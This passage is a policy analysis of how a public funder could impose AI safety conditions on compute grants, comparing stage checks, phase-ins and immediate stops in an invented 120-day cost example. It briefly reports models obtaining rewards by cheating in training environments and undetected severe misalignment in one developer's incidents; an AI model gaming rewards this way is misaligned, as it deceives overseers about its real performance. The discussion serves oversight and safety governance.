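The dissent report is a good idea that a funder could copy cheaply. But everyone with a veto works for the company and knows what a delay would cost it. A public funder should add at least one reviewer who has no stake in the model. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. It describes full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities make AI harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A funder that wants to review pre-training would have to write those guidelines itself.

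OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. All training falls within the research stage, so a funder that copied only these three stages would have no review between pre-training and post-training.

Waiting until release to apply the condition would be a mistake. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release gave no warning of the severe misalignment in its summer incidents. It has since added tests for that kind of behaviour, but says such testing is still difficult. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' written policies already typically schedule evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment.

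Anthropic's review of its training environments in April 2026 gives some idea of what a mid-training check can find. The company froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month and required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before it could enter another training run. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. Some problems still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A funder would need to sample the developer's decisions instead of just confirming that a review took place.

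Another option is to require a review whenever a model reaches a new level of ability. OpenAI's leaders proposed this at the end of November 2026, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code that outsiders can't check. The end of pre-training is a less exact guide to danger, but a funder can verify it much more easily.

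Small recipients shouldn't have to write as long a safety case as OpenAI's. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers below the frontier, begins with cheap preliminary evaluations. A funder could likewise ask for a full case only if those tests show cause for concern.

### A 120-day grant with a condition on day 60

Suppose a funder gives a developer 8,000 chips for 120 days, and a new safety condition arrives on day 60. The whole grant is worth 23 million chip-hours, or €46 million, and would provide about a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3. The example is invented and depends on these assumptions:

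- The chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and an hour on one is worth €2.
- The developer plans 90 days of pre-training and 30 days of post-training, followed by release.
- The condition requires it to secure the weights, monitor post-training, test for dangerous abilities and report incidents. No other rule already requires this, and the developer has none of it in place.
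- Setting up the safeguards takes 14 days. The developer can do this while training continues, unless the funder makes it stop.
- Half of the post-training compute goes on inference, as the model attempts tasks. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent, monitoring therefore uses a tenth as much compute as post-training itself.
- A check between stages leaves all the chips idle for three days, and the model passes.
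- The funder extends the allocation by the number of idle days. The developer otherwise complies as late as it can.
- The tests use a negligible amount of compute, and those before release take place after the run. Incident reporting costs nothing.

The 14 days are a loose guess based on OpenAI's two-week pause. A smaller laboratory might need longer.

| Treatment | Chip-hours lost | Value | Days with unsecured weights | Post-training days without monitoring | Required tests |
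|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 0 | €0 | 60, and after the grant | 30 | None |
| Immediate application | 3.3 million | €6.5 million | 14, with training stopped | 0 | Before training resumes and before release |
| Phase-in of 45 days | 0.3 million | €0.6 million | 45 | 15 | Before release |
| Check before post-training | 1.2 million | €2.3 million | 30 | 0 | Before post-training and before release |

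Most of the loss from applying the condition immediately comes from the 14-day stop, which wastes 2.7 million chip-hours. The stop does little to prevent theft, because thieves can copy the half-trained weights from the machines whether or not training is running. The developer could take the weights offline, but it could also secure them while training continues.

The phase-in is the cheapest treatment apart from full exemption, but its deadline falls in the middle of post-training, so for 15 days the model can act through tools without monitoring, which the condition was meant to prevent. A 30-day phase-in would avoid this for a run exactly on schedule, but a funder with twenty recipients at different stages couldn't find one date that suited them all. The timing of a check before post-training would instead depend on each run's progress.

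The funder could do better by splitting the condition, giving the developer 14 days to secure the weights while training continues and then checking the monitoring and test results on day 90. This would cost the same €2.3 million as the check alone and leave the weights unsecured for 14 days instead of 30. It would leave as many uncovered days of both kinds as immediate application, for about a third of the cost. The remaining disadvantage is that nobody would have to test the model until day 90. If that seemed too late, the developer could test a copy of the day-60 checkpoint without interrupting the run.

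These results would change if the condition arrived on day 100. The next stage would then be release, so waiting until then would leave 20 days of post-training unmonitored. Stopping for two weeks would be much easier to justify, because the model would already be using tools. For the same reason, a project with several months of post-training needs more than one check, perhaps before each new reinforcement learning run.

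A stop would also lose less computing time on a shared machine. If other users could fill three-quarters of the idle time, the total loss from applying the condition immediately would fall from 3.3 million to about 1.2 million chip-hours, roughly the same as the loss from the check between stages. Public supercomputers often have a queue of smaller jobs, so this is realistic for some funders, but less so for a funder that has rented a separate cluster for a single developer.

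If the model failed the check and repairs kept the chips idle for another ten days, the developer would lose 1.9 million more chip-hours, worth €3.8 million. With a one in four chance of failure, that adds about €1 million to the expected cost. The funder should budget for this, since a reviewer who knows there is no money for an extension will find it harder to fail a model.

A ban on certain training data would change the example most. By day 60, the developer has used about two-thirds of its pre-training data, assuming a steady rate. Starting again would waste 11.5 million chip-hours, worth €23 million, and delay completion by 60 days. The developer could filter the remaining third at little cost, but this would not remove what the model had already learned. Unless the material is dangerous enough to justify losing half the grant, the funder should apply the ban only to new awards and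 test this model for abilities the banned material might have taught it.
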